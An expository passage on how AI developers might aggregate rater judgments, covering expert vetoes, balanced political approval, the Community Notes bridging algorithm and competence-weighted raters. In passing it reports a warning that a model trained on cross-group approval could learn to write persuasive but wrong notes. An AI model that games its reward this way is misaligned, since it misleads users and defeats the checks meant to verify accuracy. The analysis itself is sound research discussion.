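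A veto makes bad answers less likely to get through, but it also blocks some good ones. Suppose five laypeople, each right 60% of the time, decide by majority vote whether an answer about a child's dose is safe, and a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time can veto it. If all their errors are independent, an unsafe answer gets past the laypeople 32% of the time but past both them and the pharmacist only 3% of the time, compared with 10% if the pharmacist decided alone. However, only 61% of safe answers reach parents, compared with 90% if the pharmacist decided alone.

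Giving more experts a veto makes this worse. If five experts each wrongly block 10% of safe answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 41% of safe answers before the laypeople vote.

A veto also favours whatever happens when nobody can agree. Whether an assistant stays neutral or takes sides by default, a veto on changing that default protects the people who wanted it. Someone has to choose the default, and people who disagree about rent control also have reason to disagree about which default to choose.

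Vetoes are easiest to defend when the expert has to identify a checkable error. A pharmacist could then block an answer that gives ten times the correct dose, but not one that leaves the treatment of a mild fever to the parents. The line isn't always so clear, since a physician who opposes abortion might call an accurate answer about it medically misleading. It would help to publish the reasons for each veto and let a second expert, chosen by neither the developer nor the first expert, overrule it. Pharmacists have licences issued by someone other than the developer, but there is no comparable licence for judging jokes or deciding whether an assistant should endorse a policy.

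### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

On political questions, a developer could look for answers that both sides accept instead of asking which side has more support. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer in this way. They first keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap

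|s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the study, 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They then rated one AI answer on each of those four issues without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the average approval for four kinds of answer by GPT-5.4.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
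|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| The model's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Each side rated its approval of the two-sided answer only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer written for that side. The two-sided answer fit the definition of neutrality best on 60% of the issues, and none of the other seven kinds of answer tested did so on more than 15%.

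This rule gives each side equal weight, whatever its size. With the averages in the table, an answer written for one side has higher average approval than the two-sided answer once that side makes up more than about 78% of the population. In a vote between those two answers, a bare majority would be enough for the one-sided answer to win if people voted for whichever their side preferred. Members of the larger side can therefore complain that each of them counts for less than a member of the smaller side. The best reply is probably that the smaller side has to use the assistant too, and will stop trusting it if it always argues against them. Stray and colleagues also allow for a version in which each side's approval is proportional to its size.

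Somebody still has to define the sides. Stray and colleagues used one survey question for each issue and left out purely factual disputes, so they asked about carbon taxes but not about whether climate change is happening. That exclusion is essential, because an answer shouldn't give a paragraph to a factual error such as a wrong dose. But some participants rejected the premise that an issue had two sides. One critic of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, the two-sided answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with an answer written for them, mainly because people disapproved of including the other side at all.

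Community Notes, a system on the social network X, applies a similar idea on a large scale. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

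For example, suppose μ is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous, so iᵤ is zero. All 80 raters on the left (f = 1) give a note 1, and all 20 on the right (f = −1) give it 0. The note's average rating is 0.8, but the formula gives it an iₙ of only 0.2 and attributes the rest to shared viewpoint, so the note fails. If both sides had given it 0.8 on average, iₙ would be 0.5 and the note would pass. (This example ignores the penalties X's system adds, which pull these numbers towards zero.) As in Stray and colleagues' rule, the 20 people on the right count for as much as the 80 on the left.

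Rules like this can leave out a lot of good material. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested X's algorithm on simulated raters. When 2,000 raters each rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. In larger simulations with 20,000 notes, it left more than 40% of them unpublished, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that good notes can also be lost because the algorithm places people on a single scale, so it can miss agreement across a different divide, and because a small language community may not have enough raters from both sides for any note to pass.

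Li and colleagues propose using the same score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note and use those predictions to calculate the note's expected iₙ, which would serve as the reward. They warn that a model trained this way might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, or learn to write notes that are wrong but persuade everyone. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test on X in which raters in every ideological group marked AI-written notes as helpful more often than human ones. That is encouraging if the notes are accurate, but agreement across groups doesn't establish that they are, because people on both sides can share a mistake.

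### An equal share topped up by competence

A developer who would rather not sort questions or define sides could give raters part of their weight as of right and the rest for competence:

wᵢ = a/n + (1 − a)qᵢ

where n is the number of raters, qᵢ is rater i's share of the total log-odds weight, and a is the part of the total that everyone shares equally. If a is 0, only competence counts. If a is 1, everyone counts the same. The table applies the formula to two groups from earlier, one with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the other with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

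| a | Group of five: each weaker rater's share | Accuracy | Group of three: each weaker rater's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 92.7% | 23.4% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 16.2% | 92.7% | 27.4% | 79.2% |
| 0.8 | 17.4% | 87.7% | 29.4% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 87.7% | 33.3% | 79.2% |

In the group of five, a can rise to about 0.74 before accuracy falls, which more than doubles each weaker rater's share. Accuracy holds up to that point only because the two experts still outweigh the other three, so every possible vote has the same result as it would without the guarantee.

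The problem is clearer in the group of three. When a is 0.5, the two weaker raters together have 47% of the weight but no influence on the verdict, so guaranteeing raters some weight does not guarantee them influence. Once a passes about 0.58, the two can outvote the expert by voting together, and accuracy drops from 90% to 79.2%.

If the developer trains a reward model on the weights rather than on a vote, the guarantee takes effect immediately. Suppose the expert chooses answer A, the other two raters choose B, and a is 0.5. The reward model predicts a 53% preference for A. With a neutral starting model and the penalty weight β at 0.1, the trained model gives A 78% of the time. Without the guarantee, it would almost always give A. The guarantee gives the weaker raters more influence, but if the question is about a dose, more than a fifth of users get the answer the expert rejected.

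The developer must still certify the experts. If it mislabels one expert in the group of five as a weaker rater and one weaker rater as an expert, accuracy under pure competence weighting falls from 92.7% to 87.3%, slightly below a simple majority. Raising *a* above 0.74 protects against such mistakes, because the verdict then no longer depends on who the developer thinks is competent. People who expect to do well on the test have a reason to want a low *a*, and everyone else has a reason to want a high one, so the dispute over competence can become a dispute over the value of *a*.

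Community Notes has a rough version of this arrangement. According to *Community Notes* (2025), anyone can in theory join and rate notes, but contributors may write notes only after their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful. X thus measures competence by the crowd's own verdicts, which requires no outside examiner but has the drawbacks of any score based on agreement.

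Equal treatment in a discussion doesn't guarantee equal influence either. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, gave each person an AI agent that interviewed them and then represented them in a group. The agents divided a budget among four priorities, and each sent one message per round. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. How close it was also depended on which language model the agent used.

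A developer could limit message length, change the speaking order each round and give everyone the same model. Stopping people from telling their agents to be stubborn would be harder. When 746 people tried the process, they preferred having an agent over giving their opinions to a single AI system that decided alone, but most would rather join the discussion themselves.
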